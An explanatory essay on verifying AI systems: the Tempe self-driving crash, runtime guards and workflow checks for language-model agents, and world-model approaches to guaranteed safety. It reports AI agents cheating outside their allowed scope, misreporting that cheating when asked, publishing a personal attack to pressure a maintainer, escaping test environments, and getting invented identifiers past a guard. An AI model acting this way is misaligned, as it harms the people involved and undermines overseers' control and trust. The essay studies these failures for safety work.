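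The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary or along the next lane |
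| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |

A proof of the network's robustness might have addressed the changing labels, and attempting one on these scans might have exposed the instability. But a stable label could still have been wrong. When the system briefly kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane rather than walk across the car's path. Proving that the system would label her correctly would have required a definition of every scan that shows a person with a bicycle, and nobody has one.

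The next failure was in ordinary software. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Engineers could have checked this part without analysing a network. They could have let the labels change in any way, assumed the measured positions were right, and tried to prove that the system predicts the path of anything that moves steadily towards the car's lane. The attempt would have failed, with a series of changing labels as the counterexample. Contracts make this kind of proof possible because it has to hold for any classifier.

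The braking rules were also a problem. According to Smart Cities Dive's account of the NTSB's findings, the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 24 metres away. The system was designed to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually.

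A closed-loop proof could have shown how early the perception system had to recognise an obstacle under these rules. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. From 20 metres per second, the car would need about 42 metres to stop under these limits, and it would travel another 20 metres during the one-second delay. The system therefore had to recognise an obstacle at least 62 metres away, or 3.1 seconds ahead, to be sure of stopping. That distance could have served as a contract for perception. In Tempe, the system was almost two seconds too late to meet it.

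The result would still depend on the model of pedestrians. Fortune (2019) quotes investigators as saying that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the final report, which is a little more precise, the system had no set expectation of where pedestrians away from a crosswalk would go, but it could predict that they would cross if it continually classified them as pedestrians. If the engineers had modeled people as crossing only at crosswalks, they could have correctly proved that the car never hits anyone in that model, but the proof would not have covered this woman.

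The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. She was distracted by her phone throughout the trip, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A closed-loop proof that assumed such an operator might well have succeeded. If the operator in the model had been able to look away for six seconds, the car would have had to avoid the collision alone, and the proof would have failed.

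Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Streetsblog USA, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company had cut the number of operators from two per car to one five months before the crash. A proof that assumed a second operator or the Volvo's emergency braking would have stopped applying once Uber removed that protection. The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing causes. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

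The operator's distraction was also partly a response to the machine. The NTSB calls it a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people pay less attention to a system that usually works. A model with a fixed reaction time leaves out this effect, and so would a similar model of people who approve a software agent's actions. If engineers improve the network so that it needs help once a month instead of once an hour, they have to measure the operator's attention again, because the old figures come from people who had more reason to watch the road.

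## What can be verified about a language-model agent

A language-model agent runs in a loop, much as a controller does. The model reads the conversation so far and writes its next action, such as a search of a customer database. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads it all again. The model corresponds to the neural network in a control loop, and everything its tools can reach corresponds to the plant.

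Take an agent that answers patients' messages for a clinic. Researchers can check it at six levels:

| Level | Example of a property | Usual method | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small changes to a message don't change the next action | Network verification | No such result exists for models of this size |
| Plan | The planned steps are in an allowed order | Model checking of a formal translation | The translation obeys the rule |
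| Single tool call | No access to records before authentication | Runtime guard | The guard stops every bad call it recognises |
| Workflow | Every path to the records goes through authentication | Search of a graph | No path in the graph skips that step |
| Surrounding software | A library never makes a memory error | Machine-checked proof | The property holds whatever the model writes |
| Effect on the environment | Nobody comes to harm | Tests and human review | A failure rate under test conditions |

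### A stable model in a long task

Verifiers can prove robustness for transformers of roughly 70,000 parameters, while language models have billions. Even if size were no obstacle, a proof that small changes to a patient's message never change the clinic agent's next action would not show that the action is correct. An agent that always skips authentication would satisfy this property. In some cases stability would be a fault, because changing one digit of a patient number should change which record the agent opens.

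Such a proof would also cover only messages close to the ones its designers chose. After the first tool call, the model's input includes whatever the tool returned, perhaps an error message or a web page that a stranger wrote. Each output helps determine the next input, so after ten steps the conversation may not resemble any message the proof covers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when someone connects it to the requirements of the whole system.

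Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step independently has a 99% chance of going right, a 50-step task goes entirely right only about 60% of the time. Errors may also cause further errors. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) suggest that agents rarely encounter the situation that follows a blocked action during training. If so, a known result about imitation learning implies that the number of mistakes over T steps could grow like T²ε instead of Tε, where ε is the error rate per step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 30, that is 0.9 instead of 0.03 mistakes. None of the 38 studies tested this hypothesis.

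### A rule about traces

A *trace* is the list of things an agent did, in order. The rule "authenticate before reading records" is a condition on traces. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the events, it becomes:

for every i, if eᵢ = read(p), then eⱼ = authenticated(p) for some j < i

Here p is a patient, and authenticated(p) means that the identity check for p succeeded. Naming the patient matters, because otherwise Ana could authenticate and the agent could then open Ben's record. Here are three traces:

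| Step | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | authenticated(Ana) | read(Ana) | authenticated(Ana) |
| 2 | read(Ana) | authenticated(Ana) | read(Ana) |
| 3 | tell Ana her test was positive | tell Ana her test was positive | tell Ana her test was negative |
| Rule | obeyed | broken at step 1 | obeyed |

Ana's test was positive, so trace 3 could leave her without treatment. Trace 3 would also satisfy rules that results go only to the patient and that the agent never changes a record. For a single test result, the clinic could avoid the problem by having ordinary code copy the result into the message. But nobody has a formal definition of "true and not misleading" for everything an agent might write.

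The order of events is much easier to check. To verify that an agent reads a patient's data only after a successful identity check, a program needs just three states per patient: *locked*, *unlocked* after the check succeeds, and *violated* after a read while locked. A guard can enforce the rule by blocking reads while locked, but it can't make the agent finish its task, and an agent that does nothing obeys every rule of this kind.

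### Checking each call as the agent runs

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for writing such guards. In their notation, the clinic's rule could look like this:

```
rule @identity_first
trigger ReadRecord
check !patient_authenticated
enforce stop
end
```

AgentSpec interrupts the agent's loop before each action, after each result, and when the agent finishes. When a rule's trigger occurs, AgentSpec runs that rule's checks, short Python functions that can examine the user's request and the trace so far. If every check returns true, AgentSpec applies the rule's response. It can stop the agent, ask the user, run a fixed action, or tell the model which rule it broke so that it can plan again.

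In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning the user's son. The agent can pay a verified family member straight away, but it must ask before paying anyone else, because a new employee might also be called Bob.

Wang and colleagues tested the guard on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and a rule fired 333 times, or 79%, although they report over 90%. The higher figure would be consistent with leaving out two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the flaw in question. Results also varied a lot between categories. The rules caught all 26 attempts to fetch data from a risky website but only 3 of 25 programs in a category about side channels, through which programs leak secrets indirectly.

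The team wrote the rules from descriptions of the same 25 categories, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would work against a danger that nobody had listed. The checks can also be crude. One compares the web addresses in a program with a list of trusted sites, and the team concedes that following the data through the program would be more accurate.

In tests with a simulated household robot, the guard kept the robot from completing any hazardous task in all ten categories. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

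### Checking the workflow before it runs

Many developers fix the order of an agent's steps in advance, as a graph. Suppose the clinic's workflow first sorts each message. Normal messages go through "authenticate", "read" and "reply". Urgent messages go through "urgent" and then to "read", skipping "authenticate". A guard would detect the missing authentication only when an urgent message arrived.

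*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) finds such faults without running the agent. The tool extracts the graph from the developer's code in any of four common frameworks. In one test, it deletes every human approval step and searches the graph from the start. If it can still reach a sensitive action, some path avoids approval. The same method works for authentication. With "authenticate" deleted, the search still finds the path "start, sort, urgent, read".

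A more general method combines the graph with a small state machine like the one that tracks locked and unlocked records. The tool explores pairs, each made up of a workflow step and a machine state. From (sort, locked), one branch leads to (authenticate, unlocked) and then (read, unlocked). The other leads to (urgent, locked) and then (read, violated), which reveals the faulty path. The clinic's workflow has six steps and the machine has three states, so there are at most 18 pairs. The result holds for runs of any length, including those that repeat a loop many times.

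However, the result applies only to the graph, which omits some details of the workflow. Agentproof records that a workflow called the authentication tool, but not whether the check succeeded, so the rule appears to hold even if the graph lets the workflow continue to "read" after a failed check. A developer can fix this by adding a separate step that the workflow enters only after the check succeeds. In one framework, Agentproof also recognises human steps by looking for "human" in their names, so it would miss a step called "manager approval".

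Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. Five had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten had no human step. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps. The results show that the tool works on such graphs, but they don't measure how common the faults are in practice.

The method is less useful for an agent that can call any tool at any time. The agent's graph has the model in the middle with a loop to every tool, so there is always a path from the start to "read" without authentication. Dantas and colleagues say that most deployed agents plan as they go, which puts them beyond this kind of analysis. Such agents need a guard instead, or their developers have to restrict what they can do.

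### Proving that the steps fit together

Ruida Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Lean4Agent*. They use Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, to prove things about what each step is supposed to achieve. (Haoyu Wang, who led the work on AgentSpec, is a different researcher.)

Their library has three layers. The first checks the structure, for example that every variable a step reads was written by an earlier step. In the second, each step has conditions that must hold before it and conditions that should hold after it. A proof then shows that every step's starting conditions follow from the original input and what earlier steps have established. In the clinic, "read" might require a confirmed patient number. If "authenticate" provides only a name, the proof fails.

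The second layer assumes that if a step's starting conditions hold, the language model can carry out the step so that its final conditions hold too. Nobody proves this assumption, called *LLMExec*, whereas for the crosswind car Marabou proved that the network met its contract. The theorem means that if every step achieves its final conditions, every step's starting conditions will be met.

The third layer checks the assumption on actual runs. Lean evaluates the conditions that have exact definitions, Python programs handle some others, and a language model judges the rest. In one run, an agent was fixing a bug in Django, a web framework. The verification step accepted the fix although tests were still failing, and the third layer traced the failure to that step. After the workflow was revised, the next attempt succeeded.

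To test whether workflows that pass the second layer work better in practice, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows for two kinds of task. For each kind, they picked three that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five other models. On 50 hard programming problems, the passing workflows solved 58% and the failing ones 43%. On questions about AI research papers, they got 37% and 28%. With so few workflows, a single unusually good or bad one could account for much of the difference. Still, the proof seems to find real mistakes, such as a step that refers to earlier evidence it has no access to, although workflows that passed still failed on 42% of the programming problems.

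A language model also wrote the conditions. People checked all 1,460 conditions in the workflows used for the experiments and found 36 errors. Correcting the errors didn't change whether any workflow passed.

### From a sentence to a formula

All of these methods need a formal rule, but most people state their rules in ordinary language. A model can translate them, but the result may be valid and still mean something else. In their review, Dantas and colleagues consider this the main bottleneck. They cite a benchmark in which models translate descriptions into PDDL, a language for specifying a planning problem's objects, starting facts and goal. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations kept the original meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may do much better, but Dantas and colleagues found no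 study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

The same weakness affects proofs about plans. In another study in the review, GPT-5 translated plans and rules into a form that a model checker could compare. It scored 96.3% on a combined measure of precision and recall for deciding whether a plan obeyed the rules, but nobody verified that the translated plans meant the same as the originals.

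People make such mistakes too. One of Agentproof's sample policies is supposed to ensure that software deployments are approved. As printed, it requires approval after each deployment, so a workflow that deploys before getting approval would pass.

The review's evidence is weak. It rates nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for judging how certain a finding is, and seven get the lowest grade, "very low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The translation figures are among the seven because they come from a single benchmark. The review may also have missed relevant work. Three of its authors screened the results of a repeat search in September 2026 and agreed that eleven studies outside the review's 38 were eligible. Ten of the eleven were old enough for the first search to have found.

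### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a study of customer-service agents, a guard blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This result supports a narrower conclusion than that guards hardly help.

The agents handled 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from a standard benchmark, with another language model playing the customer. A task counted as completed if the database ended up in the right state. It counted as safe if the agent had also authenticated the customer, obtained explicit consent before irreversible changes and used no invented identifiers. The guard was a second copy of the agent's model, with the company's rules in its instructions. It could reject an action and explain why, and the agent could then try again. After three consecutive rejections,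 the last proposal went through, but this happened in only 28 episodes.

| Percentage of tasks | Completed, no guard | Safe and completed, no guard | Completed, with guard | Safe and completed, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

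Safe completion was never lower with the guard than without it, so the review is wrong to say that enforcement reduces safe success. The models were small and failed most of the tasks even when they could break the rules. A rejection by itself made little difference. Tasks with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for tasks with neither. The clearest drawback was extra computation. The guard and an added planning stage together at least doubled the text the models processed, and nearly tripled it in one setting.

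The 94% is from a single setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. An audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail episodes. In one, the customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The database accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Most of the invented identifiers must have got past the guard, probably because it didn't recognise them. The log of such a run would show a successful identity check followed by access to an account, as the rule about traces requires.

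Sah and colleagues suggest checking identifiers with ordinary code, which would reject any that hadn't appeared earlier in the session. Agent-C, a different kind of guard described by Dantas and colleagues, has also done better. It steers the model away from forbidden calls while the model is still writing them. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The review also grades the evidence for such perfect compliance as very low, but the higher task success does show that a guard can make an agent more useful.

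### Proofs about the software around the agent

A guard written in ordinary code can itself be verified by proof. The clinic could put a small program, called a gate, between the agent and the records. The gate keeps an initially empty list of patients. It adds a patient only when the identity service reports a successful check for that patient, and it passes on read(p) only if p is on the list. So every read that gets through comes after a successful check for the same patient. This proof doesn't depend on the model, so it covers any sequence of calls that any model might write.

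A proof about software could show, for example, that a library never makes a memory error, whatever input it receives. Such proofs used to take too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Language models can now do some of this work. Dantas and colleagues describe systems in which a model writes a program together with the conditions it should meet. The verifier for Dafny, a programming language built for such proofs, then checks the program against the conditions. Because a computer checks each proof, people need to trust only the checker and the statement of the property, not the model's reasoning. One of these systems, DafnyPro, produced correct proofs for 86% of a benchmark, 16 percentage points more than the previous best. The review gives this figure its lowest grade too, partly because it comes from a single study.

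These guarantees are much stronger than any that exist for an agent's decisions, but they don't cover those decisions. A database library without memory errors will still delete the wrong patient's record if the agent requests it. The proof about the gate also assumes that the gate is the only way to reach the records. If the agent can run commands on the same computer, it might open the database file directly. The clinic would have to prove, or at least enforce, that the agent's account has no permission to do so.

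### Measuring what nobody has proved

Whether an agent would look for a way round the gate depends on the model, and so far people can only measure this. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published results from its hacking tests, in which models search for a hidden piece of text within set limits. The institute counts an action as cheating if it helps reach the goal and is either out of scope or explicitly prohibited. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

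According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model had 475 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of them (about 60), compared with 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the runs are independent, the true rate on these tasks is probably about 10–16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5–10% for Claude Mythos Preview.

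Such rates apply only to the tasks in the test, and even for those tasks, establishing a low rate takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that a model cheats less than once in a thousand runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a single case. With 475 such runs, the tester could show only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

Cheating also makes other measurements unreliable. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a person. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

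Some harm wouldn't count as cheating in such tests. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack to pressure them. Many agents have good reasons to write text and publish pages, so a rule about tool calls could have prevented the attack only by also blocking legitimate work or by judging what the text meant.

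### What human approval adds

A person who read the attack before publication would probably have stopped it, even without a rule against it. In a trace, human approval is an event that must come before an action, so a gate can enforce it the same way it enforces authentication. The approval must name the exact action, because otherwise the agent could send a different email from the one the person approved.

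Telling the agent to ask for consent is much less reliable. The airline rules in the verifier-tax study required the customer's explicit consent before any irreversible change. GPT-OSS-20B broke this rule in 10.7% of its airline episodes and GLM-4-9B in 20.7%.

The evidence on how well people judge the requests is weak. In AgentSpec's tests on risky code, the rules fired 333 times, and the reviewers let 58 of the programs run because they could do no harm. But the reviewers were the researchers, who examined each program carefully. Every instruction in the test was meant to be risky, so most of the requests should have been refused. In everyday work nearly all requests are harmless, so people may start approving them without reading them, much as the operator in Tempe stopped watching the road.

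Users may also lack the knowledge to judge an agent's work. OpenAI recommends that users supervise GPT-5.6, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, people who don't know the basics of managing code probably won't notice when the model oversteps until the damage is done. That is an opinion, not a measurement, but approval has a related problem because the person often depends on the agent's own account of what it is doing. When the AI Security Institute asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Ordinary code should therefore extract the actual command, recipient and amount from the call itself and show them on the approval screen.

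Formal tools can also help the person using a language model. In a small study of 12 people, included in the review by Dantas and colleagues, participants made better plans with a language model when a model checker tested the plans against their rules.

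## Whether an open environment can be modelled well enough for a proof

The proof about the clinic's gate doesn't need a model of the patients, because it holds whatever the agent writes. But much of the harm people fear from agents would happen beyond any gate, on other people's computers and in their lives. Proving anything about what happens there requires a mathematical description of that environment. Some researchers think such descriptions are feasible, and that powerful AI may not be safe without them. Others doubt that anyone will soon have one good enough for the dangers that matter most.

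To compare the two views, suppose a school lets an agent order its supplies. The agent reads the school's email, writes to staff and suppliers, and can spend up to £2,000 a month on a card.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of safety-critical AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that testing alone can't show that a system meets such standards, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds. Users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

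Their alternative has three parts. A *world model* describes how each of the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. This is closed-loop verification with a much larger plant, since the model has to include every future effect that is relevant to the specification.

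The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide. At level 0 there is no world model. The next levels rise from learned simulators, through models that experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, because the property holds in every possible world. Verifiers range from improvised tests at level 1 to short, human-readable proofs at level 10, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees.

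The school's spending limit can reach level 5 if we assume the computer works. The only state to model is a single number, s, the amount spent so far this month. A gate in front of the card allows a payment p only if s + p is at most 2,000, and then adds p to s. Since s starts at zero, it can never exceed 2,000, whatever emails arrive and whatever the agent does with them.

But the agent can also write to a furniture company, "Please send 200 chairs and invoice the school." The school may then owe thousands of pounds even though nothing has passed through the gate. The proof about card payments is still correct, but the assumption that the card is the only way to spend money is the first to fail. A proof about the school's debts would need a model of what suppliers do when they get an email.

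### What Britain's programme has produced

ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has been running a £59 million programme on these ideas since mid-2024, at first under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with a "gatekeeper" verifying what it does. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

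ARIA has since cancelled the part of the plan that would have developed specialised AI models, because general-purpose ones were gaining the same skills. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

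ARIA's programme overview, *Safeguarded AI*, describes eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. An earlier project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. Other teams work on theory and, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, intend to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. One of these teams, at Oxford, is working on the formal certification of "AI agents in the world".

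These foundations and ongoing projects have not yet produced a proof about an agent in an open environment, and the programme ends in 2027. ARIA attributes its retreat from physical systems to AI advancing faster than it expected, not to a failed attempt to model such a system, so the retreat doesn't necessarily support the sceptics. Verification also has a better record in cybersecurity. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter that carries a pilot.

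### Why sceptics think the model will be missing

Sceptics point out that no drone comes with a proof that it will never hurt anyone, although a manufacturer that could offer such a proof could earn a fortune. Industry's formal proofs are usually about software or chips. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, exhaustively checked the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their check could rule out design errors in the computer but not a broken transistor or a bad landing site.

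Biology is a harder case. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence a customer orders, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on their paper, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this kind of modelling would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists are a long way from it. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one of the simplest cells, a bacterium with a pared-down genome. A human body has trillions of far more complicated cells, and an infection can last for weeks.

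A perfect model would still need a starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone. Someone has to measure those facts, which can take a lot of data. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. For the school's agent, the starting state includes what each supplier believes about the school and whether a thief is already reading a supplier's email, neither of which the school can measure.

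The specification may be missing too. The school would like a guarantee that the agent never misleads anyone but, like the clinic, has no formal definition of misleading someone. A designer could use an easily measured substitute, such as "no supplier complains within 30 days". This might work well until an agent optimises for it by paying every disputed invoice immediately. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a system that plans well may need a very accurate specification.

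Finally, a proof describes a design, so somebody also has to show that the actual system, whether a machine in the room or a chatbot accessed over the internet, was built to that design. Ammann treats this as unsolved as well.

### Models that allow many behaviours

A model can be useful without predicting what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them. The proofs about pilots who can choose among several accelerations already work this way. Not knowing the exact starting state need not prevent a proof either, because closed-loop tools start from a set of states. The model needs only as much detail as the property requires. For example, the vancomycin proof's crude model of the body may be enough for a claim about one drug's concentration.

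For the school, such a model could let anyone send any email at any time, and let suppliers deliver and charge for things nobody ordered. The limit on card payments still holds in this model, but "no email ever harms its reader" doesn't. A reader who may do anything could respond to "your order has shipped" by doing something terrible, so no useful agent would pass. A model that lets other road users do anything has the same problem. To get a useful theorem, the modeller has to rule out some reactions, and each exclusion is a claim about people that could be false.

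Ammann mentions a more forgiving kind of specification, which limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. The agent would then not be blamed for a supplier who was about to go bankrupt anyway. But the model would have to include what each supplier would have done without the email, and a list of possible reactions doesn't contain that information.

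### Putting a number on the model's errors

Another reply is to admit that the model may be wrong and include this in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound like the one for TaxiNet's bright and dark blocks. If an agent is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the agent is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

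With ε = 0.1%, this is 95% for 50 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To reach 99% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 1 in 100,000.

The formula is sound, but using it requires a value for ε. Suppose the school assumes in its model that suppliers deliver and charge for exactly what it orders. The school checks its last 3,000 orders and finds no exception, so it can be 95% confident that the true rate of exceptions is below about 0.1%. If it places 100 orders a month, the chance of an exception under the formula could still be up to 10% each month and 70% over a year.

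Those orders also came from a time when nobody was trying to exploit the agent. A fraudster will look for the one kind of message that the model gets wrong, rather than pick messages at random from the school's past correspondence. Dalrymple's group use the same argument against relying on tests, and it applies equally to an ε estimated from data.

Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. A bolder answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model is that, if an AI can do this, the world must be predictable enough for people to model accurately. But a proof has to cover every possible chain of events, while an attacker has to predict only one. For example, a thief who knows that a school's bursar approves invoices unread on Friday afternoons can plan a reliable theft without modelling what every bursar might do.

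### Cheaper proofs and narrower tasks

Sceptics used to add that formal proofs take too much expert work. That objection is much weaker now that AI can write proofs for a computer to check. Ammann expects large numbers of AI agents to produce verified software on a scale that human teams never could.

This helps with the verifier much more than with the other two parts. Ammann says that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check carefully. The school had a proof that s stays below 2,000, but no reason to believe that s included everything it might have to pay.

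AI could also help to write the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using language models to turn scientific knowledge into readable programs that experts can audit. They warn that models learned from data are often confidently wrong in new situations, so they would keep many candidate models and weight each by how well it fits the evidence. For the school, suppliers might always honour the listed price in one candidate and raise it when stock runs low in another. The agent would have to be safe under both. This protects the school when it is unclear which candidate is right, but not against something they all leave out.

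The remaining reply is to attempt only tasks that need no complicated specification. Dalrymple and colleagues list examples such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain known pathogens. The synthesiser can refuse sequences on a list without a theory of disease, but it gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software of this kind but says that it's no substitute for work on AI safety, and that using it in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

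### Restricting where the agent operates

Makers of self-driving cars state an operating domain, such as certain streets in dry weather, rather than model every road, and they build the car to detect when it has left that domain. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this too, with a backup system and monitors that check the world model's assumptions, as in the Simplex architecture. Zheng and colleagues would write the operating domain into each component's contract and have the component report "unknown" when its conditions no longer hold.

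The school could limit its agent to forty approved suppliers, one price list and one delivery address. The agent would no longer write free text, only fill in an order form. The gate would also count orders as soon as they go out. Let c be the value of orders sent but not yet paid for. The gate passes a new order of value v only if

s + c + v ≤ 2,000

and then adds v to c. When the school pays for the order, v moves from c to s and the total stays the same. So s + c never exceeds 2,000, and the 200 chairs are no longer possible.

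This proof assumes that suppliers charge the listed price. The school can monitor this because the gate compares every invoice with the order and refers any mismatch to a person. The weakest assumption is now that a message from a supplier's address comes from the supplier. A thief who has taken over the supplier's email account can send an invoice that matches a real order in everything but the bank details. The gate can block payment to any bank account that a member of staff hasn't confirmed by phone. The proof then depends on that phone call, which is easier to check than the sender of a message.

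If a supplier uses its own agent, the school can't inspect it, and the supplier may replace it without notice. The safest model assumes that the agent could send any message. This assumption is tolerable here because the gate reads only a few fields of each message, but it would be useless for an agent that negotiates.

If a monitor finds that an assumption has failed, stopping the school's agent is usually harmless, unless it has just cancelled an order for emergency asthma inhalers and hasn't yet placed the new one. The backup therefore has to finish or undo any half-finished task. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest letting a system run only for a fixed period before it must be verified again. If the agent's authority expires every evening, each proof only has to cover one day.

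These restrictions make the agent less useful. It can't ask for a discount or buy from a shop it has just found, so a school with an unrestricted agent might get its supplies more cheaply.

Designers who define an operating domain also assume that they know where the system ends. The school's agent officially has two tools, email and a card, but with free use of email it could also open accounts on websites, reset passwords or ask a stranger to do something for it. The order form prevents most of this, provided that the agent can't bypass the form. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had got out of test environments, which shows that even a boundary built to contain an agent can fail.

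### Arguing for safety with mixed evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Dalrymple and colleagues want one for AI systems whose safety must be established with high confidence, and accept that the evidence can come from theory, tests or both. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for modelling, though not specifically for proof, because bridge engineers calculate the loads, add a generous margin and send inspectors.

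For the school, a safety case might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would probably fail first |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and open orders stay within £2,000 | Proof about the gate | Suppliers charge the listed price |
| Money goes only to approved suppliers | Proof, plus account numbers confirmed by phone | The person on the phone is the supplier |
| Orders match what staff asked for | Tests on past requests | New requests resemble the old ones |
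| The agent can't reach other systems | Access settings and attacks by hired testers | The testers tried what the agent will try |
| Free-text emails, if allowed, don't mislead | Review by a person | The reviewer keeps reading them |

Engineers can combine such evidence in a *fault tree*, which they use to calculate how likely a failure is from the likelihoods of the failures that could cause it. If two separate checks each miss one fraudulent invoice in 100, and they fail independently, together they miss only one in 10,000. But if both checks use the same language model, their failures may not be independent, as with TaxiNet's repeated pictures.

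*Hazard analysis* is meant to check whether the list of claims is long enough, which neither a proof nor a fault tree shows. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents happen when components that each work as designed interact badly. Her approach starts from the losses people want to prevent and treats safety as a control problem that includes the managers and operators as well as the machine. Analysts ask whether each command in the system could lead to harm if it is missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued too long.

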